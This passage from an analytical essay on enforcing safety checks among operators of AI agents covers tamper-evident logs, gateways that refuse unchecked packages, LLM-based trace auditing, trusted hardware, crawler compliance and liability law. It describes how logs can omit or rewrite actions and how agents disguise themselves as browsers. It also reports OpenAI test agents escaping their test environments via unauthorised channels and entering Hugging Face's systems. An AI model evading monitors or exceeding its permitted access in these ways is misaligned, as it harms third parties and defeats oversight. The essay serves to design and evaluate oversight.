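Figuera gives the key to the service that receives the agent's request. In the registry, the permission server would sign for approvals and the gateway for publications. Operators would then have to trust the registry and how it handles the keys, but not one another.

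This works only for actions that reach an outside service. A security evaluation on the operator's own machine has no receiver, so no independent party can sign for it. The registry could require operators to send packages to an outside evaluator that signs the result. Services may be hard to persuade to issue receipts, since they have little to gain. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A registry that issues its own receipts avoids that problem for its own part of the process.

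If the evaluator and the publishing agent have the same owner, the evaluator's receipt is no more reliable than the operator's word. Figuera's design can't detect a service that colludes with the party it is supposed to watch. It relies on at least one honest service, and on comparing receipts when an action involves several services. A registry that accepts outside evaluators would therefore need to find out who owns them.

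Shared ownership also weakens protection against tampering. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its check detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The attackers did not have the secret key, but an operator that keeps its own log does.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening biological designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. An administrator who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the chain from any point and recompute the hashes, or delete entries from the end, since a shortened chain is still valid. To prevent this, an outside party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. Operators in the registry could send both to the registry every hour, and could then rewrite only the entries added since the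 last submission.

### Actions that leave no record

A receipt proves that a recorded step took place, but not that nothing else happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed, but even a signed log can leave out an action.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent publishes two packages, both with permission. In the second, it also publishes a third package without permission and leaves that action out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only this log and confirms compliance in the first history will also wrongly confirm it in the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash don't help, because the missing action never entered the log they protect.

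*Hearsay* (2026) tested the logs that agent software writes about itself. According to Zhao, a hash chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had inserted, while a second log outside the software's control exposed all 28. The second log recorded every request to the language model and every reply. A program compared the two logs, and anything that appeared only in the second was an omission from the first. Without this automatic comparison, access to the second log did not help readers give better answers. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The log was evidence that the agent had said these words, but not that they were true.

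Numbering log entries also helps reveal missing ones. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving several agents, places recorders at points such as tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 16 to 18 shows that entry 17 is missing, but the numbering does not reveal actions that bypass every recorder.

A log server can also omit records when it answers an auditor's query. Figuera explains that if the server returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, those ten still pass every cryptographic check. An auditor can download the whole log, query several independent logs, or require the server to sign a statement that its answer is complete.

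A violation is therefore easier to prove than compliance. One package without a grant proves a violation if the list of grants is complete. To prove compliance, the auditor needs a record that no package could have bypassed.

### No receipt, no publication

The registry's gateway can provide that record because every package has to pass through it to reach other users. If the gateway refuses any package without a valid evaluation receipt, every published package will have one, and completeness will no longer depend on the operators' logs.

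Refusal also changes what an operator can gain by skipping a check. In the audited registry, an agent that skips a check gains 8 and risks a fine. With refusal, it saves the 10 that the check would have cost but can't publish. No one can install the unchecked package from the registry, so it doesn't harm the others. Skipping the check becomes useless, so the registry needs neither a stake nor a fine. Refusal also works on agents that don't respond to penalties and on operators that don't expect to stay.

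The receipt has to match the submitted package. If it certifies only that an evaluation took place, an agent can evaluate an empty file or reuse the receipt from an earlier version. The gateway can block both if the receipt contains the evaluated file's hash, which it compares with the hash of the submitted file. An operator could still commission a superficial evaluation of the right file, or send the package to customers without using the registry.

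Some checks, such as monitoring a package for a week after release, happen too late for the gateway to require a receipt before releasing that package. The gateway can instead hold back the agent's next package until the receipt arrives. An operator would still have no reason to monitor its last package, so the registry would still need a stake for that one.

Checking every action before it takes effect appears to be practical. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway between an agent and its tools that can allow a call, block it or pass it to a person. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond. With only 48 attacks tested, the gateway could still miss about 6% of similar ones, and the attackers did not adapt to it.

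A mistaken refusal usually harms a careful agent less than a mistaken fine of 106.7, because the agent is delayed but can correct the problem or appeal. But a gateway that refuses whenever it is unsure will stop all publication if the permission server fails. Operators may also suspect that the gateway waives the rules for some members. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes receipts that record why a gateway allowed, denied or waived a step and which policy applied. Publishing these receipts would let operators compare how the gateway treats each of them.

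### False claims and borrowed receipts

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained one of six types of false claim. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87%. The 94.2% rate for invented calls is surprisingly low, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Basu inserted the false claims systematically and notes that real ones may be subtler. Part of the system relies on the model to label which of its claims are inferences, so a dishonest model could mislabel them.

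The signature in Basu's receipt format covers the hashes of the input and output but not the number of results. Altering that number would therefore not invalidate the signature, contrary to Basu's claim. To detect the change, a verifier would have to recount the results from the original output.

An agent could also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong item, such as a valid security evaluation of one package to a different package, or of last month's version to today's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a receipt designed to prevent this. A single hash covers the agent's claim, the passage that supports it, the sequence of steps that produced it, and the version of the source, so moving any of them to another receipt changes the hash.

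The design detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions (99.6%) and wrongly rejected 0.31% of valid receipts. The combined receipt caught 99.2% of claims moved to another receipt, compared with 18.0% for a citation with an independent log and 22.7% when those two records shared a run number. Writing the combined receipt and checking it twice took about 2 milliseconds in total, while rerunning the agent's task to confirm the result took nearly 17 seconds.

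These tests assumed an honest recorder, and the design would not stop an operator that controlled its own recorder from inventing the entire run. A valid receipt also doesn't show that the cited passage supports the claim. In a smaller test, the system rejected all 144 altered receipts but accepted all 16 unsupported claims that shared words with their source. A stricter check of meaning still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate test of 384 pairs. Similarly, the registry could contain a genuine evaluation report that doesn't justify the verdict "safe".

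### Auditing only suspicious actions

Finding harmful actions that a gateway's rules don't cover still requires reading the logs. Language models can do this, but having them examine everything is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses simple rules to choose which actions a model examines. A rule can match a single risky command, or a sequence such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, the model reads the log up to that point and can block the action before it takes effect.

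The model that audited the actions also revised these rules and its own auditing instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed violations and false alarms. It kept a change only if it raised a score, which was the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate and a small deduction for tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of agents performing simulated office tasks. The final test had 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe.

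| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Selective audit, original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Selective audit, improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The improved rules saved 69% of the tokens. Selective auditing saved 82% and 86% in two small simulations, one with an outsider trying to obtain a secret key and one with a compromised agent trying to destroy a database. It still detected all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. Most of the savings came from the harmless runs, in which the rules selected almost nothing for review. A system whose agents often have legitimate reasons to handle keys or delete data would probably save less.

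The 72.8% detection rate is based on 59 detections. In 14 of these, the model's provider refused to process the log, and Zhang and colleagues counted the refusal as a detection. In one case, the provider objected to a task because it asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted the log once the researchers removed that word. Without the refusals, the detection rate might be as low as 55.6%. The false alarm rate also varied, reaching 24.2% on another set of runs.

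The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the logs. An operator that keeps its own log could leave out a harmful action, and then neither the rules nor the model could detect it.

### What these rates mean for fines

Applying the deterrence condition to these rates gives fines for the registry, where an agent gains 8 by skipping a check. In the table, each run or receipt in the tests counts as one package.

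| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fine if every package is covered | Fine at an audit rate of 0.1 | Expected loss of a compliant agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actions with Receipts*, all substitutions | 99.6% | 0.3% | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.02 |
| NABAOS, invented tool calls | 94.2% | 4.0% | 8.9 | 88.7 | 0.35 |
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 11.5 | 114.8 | 1.35 |
| Selective audit | 72.8% | 5.9% | 12.0 | 119.6 | 0.71 |
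| Selective audit without refusals | 55.6% | 4.4% | 15.6 | 156.3 | 0.69 |

Differences in audit accuracy change the fine needed for deterrence by at most a factor of two, whereas auditing one package in ten instead of all of them multiplies it by ten. An audit that uses fewer tokens can therefore deter more than a more accurate one, because it can cover more packages. With the tokens needed to audit every action in 10% of packages, the registry could apply the selective method to about 33%, which would reduce the fine needed from 114.8 to 36.5.

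These fines would deter an operator only if its violations were as easy to detect as those in the tests. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, the selective rules had skipped the action that revealed the violation, such as an upgrade to a software component or browser clicks that the log recorded only by number. An operator that knew of such a gap would use it every time, so a fine based on the average detection rate would not deter it.

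Most flags would also be false in a registry where violations are rare. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' test runs were unsafe, but if only 1% of packages in a registry broke a rule, just one in nine packages flagged by the selective audit would have broken one. This strengthens the case for auditing flagged packages a second time before imposing a fine.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

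When a check has to run on the operator's own computer, the hardware can provide the receipt. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. It computes a hash of the program loaded into it, and the platform signs a statement that this program turned a given input into a given output. Others can compare this hash with that of the published version.

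In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this method to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a public safety filter, while keeping the agent itself private. Verification detected every simulated attack, including changes to the filter's code, the signed statement and the answer. Running inside the protected area took 25% to 38% longer, and producing the proof added about a tenth of a second.

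The machine cost 19 cents per hour instead of 1, or 18.5 times as much. Most of the difference came from needing more memory, so the increase would be smaller for an operator that already used a large machine.

An answer can be harmful even if its proof is genuine. One of the filters detected only 54% of unsafe content in the tests, and a malicious developer can study its public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn that proof a filter ran "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In the registry, the hardware could prove that the approved evaluation program examined this exact package, which rules out the empty file, but not that the program found the package's flaws.

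Operators also have to trust the cloud provider or chip maker behind the signature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that how reliable the evidence is depends on the hardware's design and the list of approved program hashes, which someone has to keep up to date. Rivals that distrust each other may still accept the same chip maker, unless one of them owns it.

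A zero-knowledge proof replaces this trust with a mathematical check that a computation produced a given result. Anyone can run the check without seeing the computation's private inputs. But producing the proofs is slow. According to Basu, one system for language-model agents takes minutes to produce each proof, and another is reportedly thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Other researchers built these systems, and Basu did not test them.

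Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor trusted hardware establishes that a result is true, because a model that runs correctly can still give a false answer. At these speeds, trusted hardware is more practical for a registry that evaluates every package. A zero-knowledge proof may be worth the wait for a rare and valuable action if the parties can't agree on a hardware maker to trust.

### Payment mandates

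Permission receipts are also useful when agents spend money. A payment mandate is an account holder's signed permission for an agent to pay a given recipient up to a set amount before a set date. The payment service refuses any transfer that doesn't match the mandate, so an agent gains nothing by skipping the permission check.

*Matoi* (2026) tested refusals of this kind on simulated attacks. The system refused transfers to the wrong recipient, amounts changed after preparation, amounts above the limit, and transfers beyond the permitted number. When an agent submitted the same transfer twice, it went through only once. Each test condition had just five trials of each kind.

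Another 35 attacks failed, but all had an unauthorised recipient, so none reached the checks on the amount. *Matoi* notes that these attacks are therefore not evidence that the spending limits work.

A mandate can cover several payments. Zhao recommends approving a defined batch at once, because people who have to approve every action may start to do so without thinking. The account holder may still misunderstand what the mandate permits.

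Mandates mainly protect the person paying, but they could also support the registry's safety rules. A buyer could make payment conditional on an evaluation receipt with the same hash as the delivered package. An agent that skipped the evaluation would then not get paid, even if it delivered the package outside the registry.

### What receipts reveal

The more a receipt records, the more it can reveal about an operator's business. Figuera limits this by storing hashes instead of the data itself and encrypting the body of the receipt. The unencrypted part still shows which service signed the receipt and contains a code derived from the agent's access token. A rival could learn how actively an agent uses a service by counting how often the same code appears. Anyone who obtained the token could find all its receipts.

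Encryption can also prevent an auditor from reading the receipts. Figuera's design protects owners whose agents run on someone else's computers, so only the owner can read the receipts. In the registry, the owner may be the party skipping checks, so the registry would need to keep its own readable copy or require that receipts also be encrypted for its auditor. If only the owner can read a receipt and loses the key, nobody can read it again.

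Log audits expose more information than receipts do. The method that Zhang and colleagues tested gives the auditing model the agent's full commands, messages and written reasoning, which could include trade secrets and customers' data. Trusted hardware offers more privacy because it can prove that a check ran while keeping the agent's instructions secret.

Zhao recommends that independent records contain only the fields needed to decide whether an agent followed the rule, with limits on who can read them and how long they are kept. For the permission check in the registry, those fields are the package's name, the file's hash, the grant and the time. The file's contents and the agent's reasoning can stay with the operator unless auditors find a reason to ask for them.

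## What happens in shared systems already in use

Web crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Every page a crawler fetches is worth something to its operator, so operators can make money by cheating, which nobody did in those tests. Before fetching anything else, a crawler is supposed to read robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner lists the pages each crawler may visit. This permission check is much like the registry's, except that a crawler that skips it still gets the page.

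### Crawlers and robots.txt

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and isn't legally binding. Site owners have good reason to look for violations, since they pay for the traffic and may lose visitors to AI-written answers. A site's server log shows which pages a crawler requested and whether it requested robots.txt first. It also shows the name the crawler gave, which may be false.

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues ran a controlled test on one busy university site in early 2025. They used four versions of the site's robots.txt file, each for two weeks. The first was permissive, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third asked most crawlers to stay within a single directory, and the fourth asked them to stay off the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two.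 The table gives the results for some of the others.

| Crawler (operator) | Promised to comply? | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
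| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (various) | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Under the full ban, the percentage is the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to read.

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less than lenient ones. Average compliance was 62% for the 30-second delay between requests, 31% for the single-directory rule and 26% for the full ban. But many crawlers already waited 30 seconds before the delay rule was introduced, and a crawler that visited only once counted as complying with it. The average for the full ban also obscures a split among the eight crawlers in the table, four of which obeyed it completely while the other four almost entirely ignored it. The study left out crawlers with fewer than five visits under any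 version, so it may have missed some that read the ban and stayed away.

Some of the apparent violations may come from impostors, since anyone can give a program the name of a well-known crawler. Kim and colleagues attribute to impersonation some of the violations recorded for crawlers that otherwise comply.

### When operators decide that the rule doesn't apply

An operator can also openly skip checking robots.txt. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. According to PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing, OpenAI in December 2025 removed its promise that this fetcher would follow robots.txt. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file.

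In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI services' fetchers read robots.txt, the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers. In autumn 2026 they asked AI services questions about pages on two sites of their own. Each web address contained a tag for the service being asked, so they could attribute every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The fetchers of OpenAI and xAI never requested it. Both sites allowed all crawlers, so the test doesn't show whether any fetcher would have ignored a ban.

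In the earlier experiment, ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt under the full ban. OpenAI's change of policy is the most likely explanation for the difference, although the two studies used different sites and methods.

Without the tags, Chen and colleagues could not have identified xAI's requests. Its fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac, sent a median of six requests per question and used addresses in more than a thousand networks. A site owner looking at the same log would probably have mistaken the requests for human visits.

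Larger surveys count only the crawlers they can identify. TollBit, which monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge them, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure of 3.3%. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year was 30%, with ChatGPT having the highest rate at 42%. In the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land, about 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites.

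These figures don't show that compliance improved in 2026, because the last one is a share of fetchers and the others are shares of requests. They also depend on how many sites ban a given bot, since a bot can break a ban only on a site that has one. Only 9% of European sites ban Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, including requests from fetchers whose operators reject the rule.

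The choice of sites also affects the results. TollBit's 2026 sample covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Bots ignored European sites' rules nearly three times as often as North American ones, and TollBit also found heavier scraping in Europe. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that neither Cloudflare nor DataDome, which both sell protection against bots, saw the same regional gap in scraping in its own data.

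### Signed identities, blocking and charging

Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, so it can block requests before they reach a site. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Since 15 September 2026, the default for new domains has also been to block agents that fetch pages for a user, if the page carries ads. Such blocking turns a voluntary check into something like the registry's gateway, as long as Cloudflare can tell what is making the request.

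Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes Web Bot Auth, a method by which agents sign their requests so that sites can verify who sent them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Six gave themselves browser-like names and used home or local network addresses, which made them look like human visitors. A signature also doesn't commit an agent to following the rules. OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, but another OpenAI tool, its page fetcher, skips robots.txt.

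A verified identity gives an operator something to lose. Under rules Cloudflare announced in July 2026, bots that abuse a site's stated limits on reusing its content lose their verified status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. PPC Land quotes the company as calling this "a deterrent with teeth". Like exclusion from the registry, the threat is weaker if an excluded agent can easily return under another identity. An agent that passes for a person using a browser can return without a new identity.

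Blocking bots by name can put those that identify themselves honestly at a disadvantage. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, recounts a case that Cloudflare documented in August 2025, in which Perplexity used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* acknowledges that established search companies can use one crawler for both search and AI training, that site owners hesitate to block such a crawler, and that this advantage encourages newer companies to evade the rules.

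It is unclear whether courts will penalise agents for hiding what they are. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a retailer obtained a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside its customers' accounts, in a dispute mainly about the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself. A US appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

Sites that enforce their rules bear the losses themselves. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers and Wharton, which found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If blocking makes AI companies more willing to pay for content, other publishers benefit without losing traffic. This is another case of second-order free-riding. A default set by a large network reduces the problem because individual sites no longer have to act first.

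Googlebot is harder to block than most crawlers. Google uses it for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), Cloudflare's report on its first year of default blocking, puts Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%.

Websites now commonly refuse requests from AI crawlers. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, found that in September 2026, 38.1% of crawler requests received an error in the category that includes refusals and missing pages, up from 33.1% in January. Deliberate refusals alone made up 23.8%. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They credit Cloudflare's controls with giving publishers more bargaining power, but Cloudflare sells those controls, and the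 count starts two years before default blocking began.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store fetched pages and use them to answer other users' questions. A publisher that charges per fetch is therefore paid once, however many answers the stored copy supports, and can't tell from its logs how many there were. In July 2026, Cloudflare moved from charging for each crawl towards paying publishers when an answer uses their content. This ties payment more closely to the content's value, but AI companies hold most of the evidence of use.

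None of these sources compares how often the same crawlers broke the same sites' rules before and after enforcement began. The effect of default blocking is also hard to isolate, because it arrived while AI traffic was growing, more sites were writing bans and OpenAI was withdrawing its promise. A fall in recorded violations would not by itself show that enforcement worked, since it could mean either that more crawlers comply or that more of them avoid detection.

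### Deposits on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain maintained by validators, programs that propose and confirm new blocks of transactions. Each validator's operator deposits ether (ETH), the network's currency, and can lose some or all of it depending on how the validator fails.

A validator commits a serious offence if it signs two conflicting messages, for example two different blocks for the same position in the chain. Anyone who has both messages can prove the offence, because only the holder of the validator's key could have signed them. Nobody has to judge quality or guess at motives. The network then "slashes" the validator, which means it expels the validator and takes part of its deposit.

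A validator that goes offline leaves no such proof. The missing message looks the same whether its operator is saving on maintenance or the power has failed, so the network charges very little for it. According to Consensys, a company that develops Ethereum software, a slashed validator that misses its duties while waiting to leave loses about 0.000008 ETH every 6.4 minutes. At that rate, a day offline costs 0.0018 ETH. AMBCrypto reported that each validator in a mass slashing in September 2025 lost about 0.3 ETH, or roughly 1,300 dollars, which equals the penalty for about 167 days offline. Penalties have changed over the years, and Consensys says earlier slashings typically cost about 1 ETH.

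By June 2026, Rated, a service that tracks validators, had counted 573 slashed validators in a network of roughly 1.2 million. They were slashed in 151 events, the largest of which involved 77 validators. Other participants detect the offences. Rated credits Coinbase's validators with reporting 57 of them, Kraken's with 38 and Binance's with 31.

The count would be this low if deterrence worked, but also if operators rarely had anything to gain from conflicting signatures. At least some of the punished operators were careless rather than dishonest. AMBCrypto reports that 39 validators lost money in September 2025 through operators' mistakes. In one incident, a move between service providers had left two copies of the same validators running, and both signed. This matches the theory of punishment under noisy evidence, in which only accidents are punished if the threat deters every deliberate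 offender.

The penalties may still have made operators more careful. Operators with more than 5,000 validators account for 243 of the 573 slashings since launch, but only one in the past year. Individuals running validators alone account for 227, including 26 in the past year. The improvement could come from fear of losing deposits or from better software, and the two effects can't be separated using Rated's figures.

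The fine also depends on how many others offend at about the same time. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that a slashed validator pays a second penalty after 18 days. The amount rises with the total deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing. The penalty is small for an isolated mistake but can take the whole deposit in a coordinated attack. A shared software fault may look like an attack under this rule, so large operators have a reason to vary how they run their validators.

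Skipping a safety check in the registry leaves no proof of the offence, so it is more like going offline than like signing twice. The registry could make some violations easier to prove by requiring agents, as a condition of publishing, to sign both the file they send to the evaluator and the file they publish. If both signatures refer to the same version of the package but the files differ, the signatures are evidence against the agent.

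Comparable records for AI services are harder to find. Shi and colleagues used simulations and Qazi used a model, so neither counted deposits lost in practice, as Rated did for Ethereum.

### An agent registry with nothing at stake

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for listing AI agents, is further along in adoption. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the three-blockchain study discussed earlier, covers its use from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. By then, operators had registered 173,473 agents, and users had left more than 150,000 pieces of feedback.

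The ERC-8004 standard provides for three registries, for identities, feedback and validation. In the validation registry, independent validators would record checks of an agent's work, and some could back their verdicts with a deposit. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working copy of this registry on any of the three blockchains. Giving feedback required no deposit either. ERC-8004 therefore produced no audits of agents' work in that period, and no deposits were forfeited.

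Operators could skip almost anything without losing money. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The registrations are public, but nothing happens to an operator whose entry is empty.

Reviewers could rate an agent without completing the transaction they were supposed to be reviewing. The software bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. The study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups of false identities. Removing their feedback left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no valid feedback. These shares depend on the method used to flag reviewers, which could miss careful manipulators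 or catch some genuine users who behave alike.

The standard also lets ratings take almost any value, and some users entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the ratings field. One extreme number can therefore ruin an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, which a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce to zero. The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

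The standard leaves filtering reviewers and calculating scores to others, but the study found that the reviewer-reputation systems the standard relies on for this did not yet exist. Identities are also transferable tokens, so an operator that wants a good record could buy an agent that already has one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little activity. A public record of conduct can't replace a sanction when an entry costs less than a cent and nobody loses anything for posting a false one.

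### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents harming an outside party came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Because OpenAI ran all the agents, the case provides little evidence about bargaining among rival operators.

OpenAI states that the agents were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels and entered third-party systems, contrary to the goals of their assigned tasks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes they acted without malice and were trying to solve the evaluation problem. In that respect they resemble the agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark that broke rules without being told to, in order to meet a target.

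A penalty could have changed only OpenAI's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Acting on those signs would have taken OpenAI time and computing power, while much of the harm from not acting fell on others.

Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, contain it and work out what had happened. Axios reports that the agents also entered other third parties' environments.

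Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from its records but could not tell from them whose agents were responsible. It rebuilt more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It published its findings on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. It first attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. The later report attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model of similar size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

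Signed agent identities would probably not have closed this gap, because they identify only agents that use the approved route, and these agents had left it. A record of everything leaving the test environment, kept where the agents couldn't change it, would have been more useful, especially if Hugging Face could have queried it.

OpenAI's losses did not follow any published scale of penalties. It investigated extensively with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had to publish an account of its own missed warnings, and faced a report to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said at the time that Hugging Face might or might not withdraw the police report, and that the incident would probably raise questions about liability and disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed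 that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which may have limited the damage to OpenAI's reputation. A laboratory deciding how closely to supervise its next test knows what the supervision would cost, but can't easily estimate losses like these.

The incident became public because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI then came forward. Intrusions that the victim doesn't notice, or that no laboratory admits to, aren't counted. Penalties therefore have to leave a laboratory better off if it comes forward than if it stays silent and risks discovery, as with the registry's charge for confessing.

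## Laws, contracts and insurance that make the operator pay

If an operator skips a check, the registry can take its stake and its future access. With a stake of 50 and a continuation probability of 0.9, these are together worth about 188. If an unchecked package does 5,000 of damage to users outside the registry, the registry's harshest penalty is less than 4% of the damage. A court can make the operator pay out of its other assets, a regulator can fine it, and an insurer can raise its premium or refuse to cover it.

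Courts mostly award compensation, so an operator that loses a case usually pays only for the harm. When an agent skips a check in the registry, it gains 8 and the other nine agents lose 2 each, or 18 in total. Compensation therefore deters skipping only if the victims recover their losses at least 44% of the time, which is unlikely when each loss is so small. Lawsuits are better suited to large losses with an identifiable victim. An operator can also run its agent through a company with almost no assets, in which case a court may collect no more than the registry could.

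### Blaming the agent

The law already holds businesses responsible for much of what their software does. US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Under a statute that nearly every state has adopted, a contract can bind a company even if its software agreed to the terms without human review.

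California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies the same principle to AI. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

The victim still has to prove the case. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel at which a former Federal Trade Commission official listed what a negligence claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. For a skipped security check, the causal link may be the hardest to prove, because the victim has to show that the check would have found the flaw.

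Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. A nonprofit is suing OpenAI under California's computer access law over intrusions by OpenAI's agents, so a court may have to decide how far such a law reaches.

### One loss, three companies

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents work together. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a case in which company X's agent takes on a job and hands part of it to company Y's agent, which calls an agent from company Z. The interaction causes a loss that no single agent's output would have caused, and no person chose that combination of agents.

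Existing doctrines fit this case badly. Product liability rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Rules that hold a principal liable for someone acting on its behalf require the principal to have authorised the act. A court can divide fault among several wrongdoers only if it knows what each agent received and passed on, which most such systems don't record. AB 316 stops X from blaming the AI but still lets it blame Y and Z.

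A simple calculation shows why companies may prefer not to keep records. Suppose one job in a thousand goes wrong and causes a loss of 6,000, or 6 per job on average. Each company is at fault in a third of these cases. Keeping a log costs a company 1 per job, and the log shows whether that company was at fault. The figures are invented, and a court could apply any of three rules:

- **Proof required:** the victim recovers only if the logs identify the company at fault.
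- **Shared presumption:** if the logs don't identify that company, all companies without a log split the loss.
- **Strict presumption:** companies without a log split the loss even if another company's log shows that it was at fault. If all three kept logs, the company at fault pays.

The table shows X's expected cost per job, including the cost of any log it keeps.

| Other companies that keep logs | Proof required | Shared presumption | Strict presumption |
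|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 with a log, 0 without | 3 with a log, 2 without | 1 with a log, 2 without |
| 1 | 3 with a log, 0 without | 3 with a log, 2 without | 1 with a log, 3 without |
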